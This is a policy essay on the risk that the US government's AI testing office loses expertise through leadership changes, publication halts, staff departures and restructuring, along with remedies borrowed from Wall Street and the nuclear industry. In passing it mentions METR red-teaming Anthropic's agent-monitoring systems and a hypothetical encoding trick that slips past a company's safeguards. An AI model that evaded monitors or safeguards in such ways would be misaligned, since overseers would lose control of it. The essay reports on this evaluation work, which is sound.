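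The office also took on more work. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, according to CAISI, ranging from the science of measuring AI to analysing international competition. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to help with these tasks by applying for federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits.

Staff wrote down more of their methods during this period. NIST published a draft guide to testing language models and AI agents, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. It also published a paper on analysing test results statistically and another on monitoring AI systems after release. A future team could read all of these without having met the people who wrote them.

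The renaming itself probably caused little loss of know-how. It may have led some people to leave, but in the following months the office was recruiting, publishing and taking on new tasks, which would be surprising for a team that had just lost most of its experts.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the office. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) gives a slightly different account in *SCOOP*, writing that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead.

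Burns was in the job for only four days, too short a time to learn much that the office could then lose. The office lost what Burns might have brought, including knowledge of two of the main developers and a reputation that could have attracted other researchers. Waldinger's evidence from German universities suggests that losing such a recruiter can do lasting harm, but Burns was not there long enough for anyone to measure that effect.

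Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. News came on 20 July that Fall had resigned after about three months in the job. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The Commerce Department expected to announce a successor in the coming weeks. Meanwhile Raman, a former engineering dean who had taken charge of NIST only on 30 June, became the office's acting director.

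ABC News reported on 8 November that the office still had no permanent leader. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST and so probably has little time to recruit a chemist or settle a dispute with a developer about a test.

By then the office had its present name, which appears on its careers page, updated on 30 September. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" applied across the executive branch. The renaming is therefore not evidence that the office's work changed.

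### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026, while Fall was in charge, Trump signed an order that gave other agencies a large part in testing AI. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, described the order in a letter to the White House. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

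A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the office to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. Officials were growing more worried at the time that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The office would probably keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the office was already doing.

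The security concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of the attacks a model can carry out might help a criminal choose a model, or encourage someone to try an attack they had thought was beyond them.

The halt was only partial, however. On 17 July CAISI released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model. The report found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model released roughly six months earlier. The results on safeguards were mixed, though CAISI thought the model might resist hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

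Since the second renaming, NIST has posted the office's draft guide to evaluating uplift and a document on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI. ABC News therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. Both documents are about methods, and GLM-5.2 was a model anyone could already download, so the halt may apply mainly to results on American companies' models. Alternatively, officials may be approving publications one at a time.

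### What happens to unpublished work

An unpublished assessment can still be part of the government's institutional memory if someone can find it and is allowed to read it. The explanation behind the scores would be more useful to a successor than the scores themselves, which may not matter much because new models soon replace the ones tested. The GLM-5.2 report has appendices on its tests and methods, and when officials withhold a report like this, they withhold the appendices too. Staff who write only for colleagues may also explain less, because their readers already know how the office works.

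A future team in the same office could probably read many of the unpublished files. NIST describes the office's job as leading unclassified evaluations, so its own reports need not be secret. But only people with clearances could see the results of the new classified process, and the NSA might hold those records instead of NIST. The new team would also have to know the records existed before it could ask for them.

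Without access to the office's assessments, testers outside government could not look for broken tasks in them or continue using their methods if the office closed. The US office had itself learned of a difference in test settings from transcripts that other testers shared.

Allies may still see some of the office's work. Transformer reports that the American and British offices have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, and they jointly published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. UK AISI may therefore hold unpublished findings, and its staff may understand how the Americans reached them. But this sharing depends on continued permission from the US government, as did British testers' access to new models in September.

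Senator Budd asked the White House to let the office publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help later researchers, and that the office's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd also accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted the two bodies to work together. The office could publish and still work with the NSA if it released its methods and kept the most dangerous results secret, which would preserve much of what a successor needs.

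The halt also makes any decline in the office's work harder to notice. Before June, a long gap between assessments could have meant the office was short of skilled people, but now it might only mean that officials have not given permission to publish. Mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected if few people outside the office can read the reports.

### Closer to the White House

According to a report in The Information, which Reuters summarised on 12 October, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios six months earlier to co-manage the testing office. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The administration was now planning to move three of the testing office's senior officials, whom the report did not name, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

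In November, two former government officials told ABC News that officials at the testing office had recently been asked to report informally to part of the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Neither account confirms that the three officials have moved, and the careers page still describes the office as reporting directly to NIST's director.

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the office's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. This gets some support from events in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Transformer reported that the office's recent test results seemed to have little influence on that decision. It came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

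After Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, it said the office's researchers had tested the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell. This was the company's account of their opinion, and the halt to publication made it harder for outsiders to check. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks.

The administration can reasonably argue that the office's knowledge was not reaching the people who made decisions. Someone who can explain what a transcript means may be more useful working near those people than in another department. ABC News also reports the view that closer ties to the president could give the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

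Critics told ABC News that the White House might politicise the office's work and officials could alter or play down findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said institutions like it needed nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Testers who expect trouble over an unwelcome result may word it more cautiously, and later readers of the file would not know what the testers had thought.

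Moving three officials would keep their knowledge in government, at least for now. They could still answer questions from their former colleagues, but the testing teams would lose the daily contact through which people pass on tacit knowledge. The government could also lose the officials' knowledge sooner, because White House advisers usually leave when a president does, while career staff at an agency like NIST can serve under several presidents.

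### Money and staff

According to figures from ABC News, UK AISI's budget is about eight times the American office's $10 million, but Transformer reports an American budget of about $15 million for 2026 and a British budget almost six times as large.

Most of the difference comes from a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for the office, which also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. The office is spreading the loan over two years, which adds $5 million a year. The two comparisons are consistent with a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

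The loan helps the office now but does less to help it keep its staff. When the loan runs out, the office's budget will return to $10 million unless Congress provides more, as a House bill would. The office therefore cannot safely use the loan to promise long careers.

UK AISI also has over three times as many staff as the US office and up to about twice as much money per employee. It can spend some of that money on computing power and outside specialists, such as the company that helped build Zero Energy.

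Neither Transformer nor ABC News says how many people work at the American office, so it is hard to judge how serious the departures ABC News reported in November were. Losing five people would be a serious loss for an office of 25 but easier to absorb for one of 100, unless all five worked on the same kind of test.

### An audit of the losses

The careers page lists six teams. Agent Security looks for ways to hijack or corrupt AI agents. The Chem/Bio and Cyber teams test for dangerous abilities in those fields. Frontier Assessment compares leading American and foreign models and tests some before release. Applied Systems studies how AI performs in real workplaces, and Partnerships manages the agreements with developers.

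None of the six teams is hiring. They may be full, have no money for more people, or be waiting for a permanent director. Applied Systems can still take visiting researchers through a national fellowship. But if experienced people are leaving the other teams, nobody is joining in time to learn from them.

| Part of the office | Lost, moved or still there | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent director | Lost; NIST's director is filling in | November 2026 |
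| Other staff | Some lost, but no public names or total | November 2026 |
| Recruitment | Stopped in all six teams | September 2026 |
| Regular public assessments of models | Halted, with at least one exception | November 2026 |
| Three senior officials | Due to move to the White House | October 2026 |
| Control of the office | Partly moved to the White House | November 2026 |
| Measuring models' hacking abilities on classified systems | Assigned to other agencies | June 2026 |
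| Six teams | Still there, but of unknown size | September 2026 |
| Voluntary testing with developers | Still there | September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | Still there | July 2026 |
| Research and testing of the most advanced models | Still there | July 2026 |
| Written guidance | Still appearing | Autumn 2026 |

Much of the best evidence about what remains is older than the reports of departures. In July, Transformer described Christiano's role and the continued testing, and said the office was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. ABC News did not say in November who had left or when, so it is unclear how many of the senior testers, including Christiano, were still there.

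The office probably lost less know-how through its changes of director than readers of the headlines might think. Burns had barely arrived before leaving, and Fall stayed only three months. Kelly's departure was probably a bigger loss, because Kelly had led the office when it made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the technical staff hold most of the skill in running tests and judging the results.

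The GLM-5.2 report suggests that in the summer of 2026 those staff could still work quickly without settled leadership. They finished it on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, during the halt to publication and less than two weeks before Fall's resignation became public. But this evidence is limited. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the office did not need the kind of help that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it with their unreleased models. A good report in July is also weak evidence of what the office could do after the departures reported in November.

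The government could answer some of these questions without revealing secrets. GAO counted how many staff at the two relocated agriculture agencies had more than two years' experience, and someone could do the same for each of the six testing teams. A team that still has most of its experienced members has probably kept most of its know-how. If a team has lost them, the office could ask the remaining staff to repeat an old evaluation from the files and see where they get stuck.

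## Can departing officials take the knowledge elsewhere?

A tester who leaves the US office still knows how to test AI models. The government loses that know-how but can regain access to it by rehiring the tester, paying the tester's new employer or reading what the tester publishes. None of these works if the skill itself has disappeared, which happens only if the tester stops using it or if it was team-specific capital, meaning it worked only alongside former colleagues.

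### Analysts who changed banks

Some of the best evidence on whether experts can take their performance with them comes from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The stars were analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best in their industry, based on votes from professional investors.

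When stock analysts changed banks, 46 percent did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later, although 85 percent of the people interviewed on Wall Street believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer. The moves should have been easy, since most analysts lived around New York and didn't have to relocate, and they went on covering the same industry for the same clients.

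Part of the problem was that the analysts lost help they had taken for granted. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get a company to provide information that an assistant at Merrill would have had in less than an hour.

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, compared different kinds of move.

| How the analyst moved | What happened to performance |
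|---|---|
| To a bank with fewer capabilities | Among the largest falls |
| To a similar bank | Fell for two years, then recovered |
| To a bank with greater capabilities | No significant fall |
| Alone | Among the largest falls |
| With colleagues | No significant fall |

These analysts were not randomly assigned to move alone or in groups, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of moving together. An analyst whose colleagues were willing to follow, and whose new bank would pay for all of them, may have been more likely to succeed anyway. The rankings also measure reputation among clients, which a bank's sales staff can improve. The 20 percent figure is not a precise estimate of what AI testers would lose by moving.

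Moving together does not always work either. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equities business took 70 people to County NatWest. Most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. This case resembles a government closing a team more than an ordinary job change does, because the old employer no longer existed. But one failed venture does not outweigh the larger study, and the American inventors whose employers went bankrupt did better if they moved together.

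It also matters whether the new employer already does the work. In *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, Groysberg and Lee found that analysts who joined an existing operation performed worse only in the short term, while those who had to start a new one performed worse in the long term too. Analysts starting a new operation lost less performance if they brought colleagues with them.

If ten testers leave a closing office for ten different employers, most will probably be less effective for a while, and they will no longer be able to do the things they could do only as a group. The government would lose much less expertise if half of them moved together to an organisation that already tested models and had enough computing power, but the government would still have to persuade that organisation to work for it.

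Relationships outside the office may also be easier to keep than those inside it. According to Anand's (2012) review of Groysberg's *Chasing Stars*, the women in the sample, 18 percent of the total, had no significant decline in performance after moving. Groysberg attributed this to their stronger relationships with clients and the companies they covered, which they built because men often excluded them from networks inside the bank. A tester who knows engineers at several AI developers could likewise keep using those contacts, but knowing whom to ask at the Commerce Department is of little use at a university.

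### Where former staff have gone

The public record of departures from the US office covers a few leaders and advisers but contains almost no information about the people who ran its tests.

Elham Tabassi was the testing office's first chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In January 2025, Brookings, a Washington think tank, announced that Tabassi would direct its work on AI and emerging technology (Brookings, 2025). Tabassi had also been NIST's chief AI adviser and a civil servant for more than 25 years, so NIST lost experience that long predated the testing office.

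Elizabeth Kelly, the office's first director, later joined Anthropic, according to XenoSpectrum's short profile *Elizabeth Kelly*. Kelly had overseen the office's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and its work with similar bodies abroad, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Much of the knowledge Kelly took to Anthropic is therefore likely to be about how governments and companies arrange testing.

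Rob Reich joined the office as a senior adviser while on leave from Stanford University, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024). Reich later described the experience in a public talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, and mentioned an affiliation with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which runs unofficial international discussions on AI. Reich said he was not a deeply technical safety researcher. Talks like this explain what the office was for, but not how to run its tests.

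Nobody seems to have publicly reported a move from the office to METR or to another government's testing team. The best-documented link with METR is a move in the other direction by Paul Christiano. Before joining the office, he started a project, meant to test companies' models, that later became part of METR, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. So some of the office's know-how began outside government, and METR would keep its own version if the office closed.

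Each likely destination would let a former tester use a different part of what they know.

| Destination | What a tester could use there | What the tester would lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Nearly all their technical skill, on unreleased models and with plenty of computing power | Independence, and access to rivals' unreleased models |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | Test design, elicitation and transcript reading | Classified information, and any access that companies refuse |
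| University or think tank | Published methods, tests of open-weight models, teaching and policy advice | Most unreleased models, and often enough computing power |
| Another government | Nearly all their technical skill, and experience of advising officials | American classified information, unless Washington shares it |

If testers are like the stock analysts, those who join a well-equipped AI company may lose the least skill. Their work could benefit the public by making the company's models safer, but the government could not use their findings as an independent check on their employer.

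An evaluator such as METR keeps more of that independence and can still test a company's systems from the inside. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A former government tester could do similar work at METR as long as companies kept inviting it in.

### What the law keeps behind

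Former officials may use their general skills wherever they like, but American law restricts some of the information they learned in government.

The strictest limits are on classified information. Officials lose access to it when they leave, and the nondisclosure agreement they signed before seeing any continues to bind them. A former tester could not tell new colleagues how well a model did in a classified test, or what intelligence agencies knew about the people likely to misuse it, unless the government had authorised those colleagues to know. Much of the reasoning behind the choice of which threats to test therefore stays inside government.

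Companies' secrets have separate protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. Penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. The Act applies to someone "being an officer or employee of the United States", so it may not cover disclosures made after they leave. Companies can still sue under other trade secrets laws, or enforce any confidentiality agreement the tester signed.

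These rules cover much of what OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers, such as unpublished details of their safeguards and lists of known weaknesses. A tester who left the office for one company could not share another company's information there. If testers often left for rival companies, developers might also become less willing to share such details with new testers.

The rules on former officials mostly restrict whom they can try to influence. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they had a substantial personal role. Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action. An official who negotiated a testing agreement with OpenAI could therefore take a job there, but probably could not negotiate changes to that agreement for the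 company.

These rules need not stop a former tester from helping a successor, because they include an exception for purely scientific or technical information if the former official follows procedures that the agency accepts. For example, a former tester now working at METR could use this exception to explain to the office how an old test worked.

None of these laws can cleanly separate a secret from a skill, and the judgement that is hardest to write down in a handover file is also the hardest for them to restrict. If a tester learned in confidence that a certain way of encoding messages got past one company's safeguards, the tester cannot legally describe the method to a rival. But the tester will probably think of trying unusual encodings early in the next test, perhaps without remembering why.

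Former officials, companies and universities can copy and adapt anything the office has published, including its guidance on cheating, because American copyright law does not protect work that federal employees produce as part of their jobs.

### What Britain could keep

Other organisations may hold some of the know-how without hiring anyone from the office. In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum under which their testing offices work together. They planned at least one joint test and said they would look into exchanging staff.

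UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from companies, universities and non-profits. They already do much the same work as the American testers and have more money for it. If the US office closed, they could continue many kinds of testing and explain the methods the two offices had used together.

They would know much less about tests that the Americans had run alone, especially on classified systems. Such a memorandum also does not normally create legal obligations, so a future American team could ask for British help but not insist on it. In September 2026 the White House showed that it could interrupt British testers' access to new American models. Britain could keep much of the know-how in use, but the United States would have to relearn it from the British.

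### What Scale AI knows about DualChem

Companies that build tests for a government also learn from the work. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the chemistry test it had developed with the US office. FedScoop reports that the partnership began in February 2025 as a research and development agreement. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but not money, so Scale is a research partner rather than an ordinary contractor.

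Scale could keep the project going through the office's changes of name and leadership. It should now know how to find suitable chemists, write questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and have other experts check them.

Scale's staff also know things about the results that a table of scores would not show. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and offered little benefit, but found no such pattern. If a new government team wanted to know whether the models or the questions were at fault, Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, would be a good person to ask.

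The government's contribution would be harder to replace from outside. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company knew how to build high-quality evaluations, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. He added that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects, though the company has an interest in more government work. Scale may be able to write new questions easily, but it would still need someone to tell it which subjects were worth testing.

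In 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale. That does not make Scale's DualChem test unreliable, but a government that relied on Scale would need officials with enough expertise to check the test.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Congress reduce such conflicts of interest by creating a federal clearinghouse to oversee private firms that audit AI models. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so that developers could not choose their own. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

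Garcia and Siegel Singh compare their proposal with car safety tests and audits of public companies. They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which makes it riskier to keep all the testing inside one agency. They overstate the case when they write that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies choose, since the American and British offices both test models. But their proposal addresses the danger of concentrating know-how in a small government team. If several accredited firms did similar work, the government could lose one and still turn to the others. The firms could also hire former officials in groups.

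The arrangement has weaknesses as a way to preserve know-how. Companies could decline to opt in, and without their fees the auditors might lose staff. If the clearinghouse often moved auditors between companies to protect their independence, the auditors would have less time to learn any one company's systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic found long collaborations more productive than single tests. Keeping each auditor with one company for a few years might be a reasonable compromise.

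Transformer describes a related plan in the draft Great American AI Act, in which the US office would license independent organisations to audit models. The most advanced developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Private firms would then hold much of the testing know-how, but the office would need to keep enough of it to tell good auditors from bad ones.

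### Is government testing replaceable?

The main objection to all these alternatives is that outside bodies lack a government's access and authority. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argues that the federal government itself should be able to test whether determined attackers could use advanced AI to cause catastrophic harm. If the government closed the institute, it would quickly have to find another way to do this, which seems like unnecessary work.

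The objection is stronger on access than on authority. Only the government can routinely combine model testing with secret intelligence and bring in experts from its weapons laboratories. A university chemist might show that a model gives accurate answers about a poison without knowing whether any group is trying to make it. But the US office already has little authority. Transformer points out that neither AI companies nor other federal officials have to listen to it, and both the office and METR depend on companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

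Outside testers could therefore take over more of the work than the objection implies, especially building and running tests. The government would still need its own people to choose which threats to test for, read the classified evidence and question the auditors' conclusions. That would take fewer staff than running every test, but they would need recent testing experience to notice when an outside report had left something out.

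## What can be saved before a team breaks up?

A government that expects to lose testers cannot record everything they know, so it has to decide whose knowledge to deal with first. The nuclear power industry has a method for this, introduced in 2002 by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the US government. According to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006), the average age of TVA's nuclear staff was close to 47 by the late 1990s, and they retired at 55 on average. About 35 percent of them retired over six years.

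### Scoring people and positions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later adopted the method and explains how to use it in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*. Managers score each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon the person is likely to leave and from 1 to 5 on how hard the person would be to replace, then multiply the two scores.

| Score | Expected departure | Difficulty of replacing the person |
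|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; three to five years to train someone; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical knowledge, but with some documents or a few people elsewhere who share it; two to four years |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important knowledge that colleagues share or documents cover; one to two years |
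| 2 | Fifth year | Routine knowledge with up-to-date procedures; less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common knowledge; recruits need little training |

If the total is 20 or more, managers should act immediately, for example by planning to record the person's knowledge and have a successor shadow them. At 16, they should plan when and how to replace the person. From 10 to 15, they should look ahead to how they will fill the position, and below 10 they only need to decide whether they will need a replacement.

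Multiplying the scores can hide a serious risk. Someone with unique knowledge who seems likely to stay has a total of 5, the same as someone with common skills who is leaving this year. The IAEA therefore recommends a plan for everyone with a position score of 5, whatever their total. It also advises managers to review the scores together, because they tend to give high position scores to their best performers, who may be easy to replace.

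### Scoring a team of six

The original departure score suits a workforce that leaves mainly through retirement. TVA asks employees when they plan to retire in a voluntary survey, which about 80 percent answer. A 29-year-old AI tester would score 1 on that basis but might leave next month for an AI company.

The IAEA's version covers transfers and other departures as well as retirement, but managers can rarely predict when someone will resign. They could instead score the chance that someone will leave within a year for any reason. For example, a score of 1 could mean a chance below 5 percent, 2 could mean 5 to 10 percent, 3 could mean 10 to 20 percent, 4 could mean 20 to 40 percent and 5 could mean anything higher. The table applies both approaches to an invented team.

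| Team member | Position score | Total using retirement date only | Chance of leaving within a year | Total using any reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation specialist, 29, the only one who can train a model further for a test | 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 50% | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Team leader, 38, who deals with the developers | 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 30% | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Engineer, 33, who runs the simulated networks | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 25% | 4 × 4 = 16 |
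| Chemist, 64, about to retire, with well-documented work | 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 95% | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Transcript reader, 27, whose work two colleagues can do | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 15% | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Coordinator, 45, who follows written procedures | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8% | 2 × 2 = 4 |

If managers consider only retirement, the chemist ranks first by a wide margin, but nobody's total is high enough to require immediate action. If they consider every reason for leaving, the specialist and the team leader both need immediate attention, and the chemist drops to fourth. The chance that at least one of the top three will leave within a year is about 74 percent (1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.75), assuming they decide independently. Their decisions may be linked, since a company that hires the team leader may want the specialist too.

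The percentages would be rough guesses in a real team. Staff are less likely to tell their employer about a job search than about a retirement, even if managers promise, as TVA does, to use the answers only for planning. Managers could start from past turnover and contract end dates.

If the government announces that it is closing the team, every departure score becomes 5, so only the position scores differ between people. Some position scores also need to change. The transcript reader scored 3 because two colleagues could do the same work, but if they are leaving too, the score should be 4 or 5. The method also rates people one at a time, so it can miss team-specific capital. If the specialist and the engineer worked out together how to run a difficult test, someone should interview them together.

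Managers then have to choose what to ask about. The IAEA has another scale for this, from 1 for documented knowledge that several people share to 5 for undocumented knowledge that nobody else in the organisation or the industry has. The specialist's skill in training models would probably score 4, because AI companies employ people who can do it. The team's reasons for abandoning a secret test might score 5. The IAEA also advises managers to consider how long the knowledge will be useful. The best prompts for one current model would therefore be near the bottom of the list.

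Contractors may hold some of the knowledge. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African electricity company, uses the same two factors and has a separate section on the risk of losing suppliers' knowledge. An AI testing office could assess this risk for a company that helped build its simulated networks.

### What each remedy can reach

Of the three kinds of tacit knowledge, bodily knowledge matters least in AI testing, where most of the work happens on a screen. The others are relational knowledge, which experts could explain if asked the right question, and collective knowledge, which people learn only by taking part.

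| Remedy | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exit interview | Relational knowledge that the expert is aware of | Relies on memory and on the questions |
| Decision log | Reasons and rejected options | Staff have to keep it up while they are busy |
| Recorded walk-through | Relational knowledge, including some habits the expert does not notice | Viewers may not see what matters |
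| Overlap with a successor | Relational knowledge and some collective knowledge | Needs a successor in time |
| Mentoring | Both kinds, if it lasts long enough | Takes years and leaves no record |
| Practice run without help | Gaps in the files that neither side knew about | Shows that something is missing, but not always what |

The IAEA's guide to exit interviews includes questions such as what employees would tell a replacement if they had only one day left, and what they had to learn the hard way. It deliberately repeats some questions in different words to catch things the employee forgot the first time. The first round produces only a list of what the person knows, how important each item is, and who else knows it. The details come later, so nobody spends time describing something that is already in a manual.

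An interview cannot recover what the expert has forgotten or never noticed. Staff are more likely to remember why they rejected a setting on the day they rejected it, so the IAEA suggests a short briefing straight after a job. A decision log records those reasons in writing at the time. The US office's guidance on cheating is a good model because it explains why staff rewrote a rule.

A recording can preserve habits that experts would not think to mention. A film of an early laser, for example, would have shown the frame that kept the wire short. But viewers may not recognise what matters, just as readers missed the significance of the short thread in the Russian physicists' published diagram. A recorded walk-through of an AI test is therefore more useful if a newcomer is in the room to interrupt with questions.

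Overlap and mentoring have the best evidence, because the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists both needed contact with people who could already do the work. This evidence comes from physics, but AI testers also have to learn when to stop adjusting a test and believe the score. The IAEA notes that mentoring leaves the knowledge only in another person's head, so an office may need a second method to produce a record.

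A team can find gaps in its files through a practice run, in which a newcomer tries to repeat an old test using only those files. The original testers do not help during the run, but afterward they add whatever was missing where the newcomer got stuck. Y-12's pilot plant served a similar purpose for Fogbank. An AI testing team should use an open-weight model, because a developer may have withdrawn the others, and should repeat the test several times so that nobody mistakes random variation in the results for a step missing from the files.

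If the newcomer got the old score, the files would be good enough to repeat that test, but the newcomer might still be unable to judge a new one. The team could check this by hiding a fault in the test, such as a misnamed file, and seeing whether the newcomer notices it in the transcripts.

Nobody seems to have compared these remedies directly. The IAEA says its method has proved useful and lists many nuclear organisations that have adopted or studied it, but admits that implementation "is often a weak point". It suggests carrying out more than 80 percent of the plans as one measure of success, but this does not show whether the successors can do the work. Levy (2011), in *Knowledge retention*, called for researchers to check such methods after years, not just months.

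The limited evidence suggests that an office should not rely on documents alone. *Understanding and managing knowledge loss*, based on case studies of manufacturing and service firms, concludes that relying only on standard procedures and databases could itself lead to knowledge loss. This is plausible for AI testing, where procedures have to change every few months.

All of these remedies need the experts' cooperation. The IAEA says one reason employees may refuse to share what they know is the fear of losing their status or their job. People whose team is closing have already lost the job, so they have less to fear from sharing, but they have little reason to spend their last days helping the employer that dismissed them. Paying them for a few extra weeks, or hiring them back briefly as consultants, would probably get better answers than sending them a form.

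### Lessons that nobody records or reads

Governments often fail to collect lessons even when nobody is leaving. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases of AI by the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. Officials said their policies did not require them to, and GAO confirmed this by reading the policies.

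In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped an AI system for suicide prevention because it was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost. Staff did not write down what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases for the same purpose.

A case at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is closer to the work of an AI tester. Staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record of their own, and FEMA kept using the supplier for another 12 months. Colleagues using the same contract after a disaster elsewhere might not know which results to doubt.

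The 13 purchases were not a representative sample, and buying AI is different from testing it. The finding is still a bad sign for testing teams, because these agencies failed to record even lessons that would have been easy to put into words. All four agreed to GAO's recommendation to change their policies to require recording lessons.

A requirement to record lessons may not be enough. Levallet and Chan (2018), in *Organizational knowledge retention and knowledge loss*, studied experts who take valuable knowledge with them when they change jobs. They examined two cases in the Canadian federal public service and checked their findings at a third agency. They found that organisations could lose knowledge they had kept if they had no good way to find and use it. They also traced losses to a lack of social ways to pass on what individuals knew.

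Los Alamos did better with the Rocky Flats archive because it had plutonium cores to make and staff who could understand another plant's notebooks. An office cannot always make sure its old records will be needed, but it can put a lesson where staff will come across it in their normal work. According to GAO, staff on Maven, a military AI programme, realised that their early contracts were too vague to hold suppliers to account, so they made the requirements in later ones more specific. A testing team could likewise change its software so that nobody can start a test without recording whether the model has internet access. New staff would then follow the lesson even if they never read the file explaining it.

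### Putting the US office in law

Congress could protect the US testing office by establishing it in law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted in June, would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The center would test American and foreign models and make voluntary agreements with developers, but could not regulate them.

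Several of the bill's terms would help the center keep its know-how. The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's. More people outside the US government would learn the center's methods, because it could exchange staff with similar offices in countries the law doesn't treat as adversaries. Each year the Secretary would have to tell Congress about any staff shortages that affected the center's work.

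The director would also be entitled to join any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. This would bring the office closer to White House decisions without separating senior officials from their teams. Being closer to those decisions is the stated aim of the planned move that Reuters reported.

The bill's other terms are weaker. The Secretary would have three months to appoint the first director but no deadline for replacing one who left, and the office has lost three directors since early 2025. The director would be allowed, but not required, to publish assessments. The bill does not mention the present office's staff, files or agreements. The department would presumably turn the existing office into the new center, but the bill would not require it to keep the same people.

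The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in separate laws. The whole section would also expire five years after becoming law, possibly before the end of the last authorised year.

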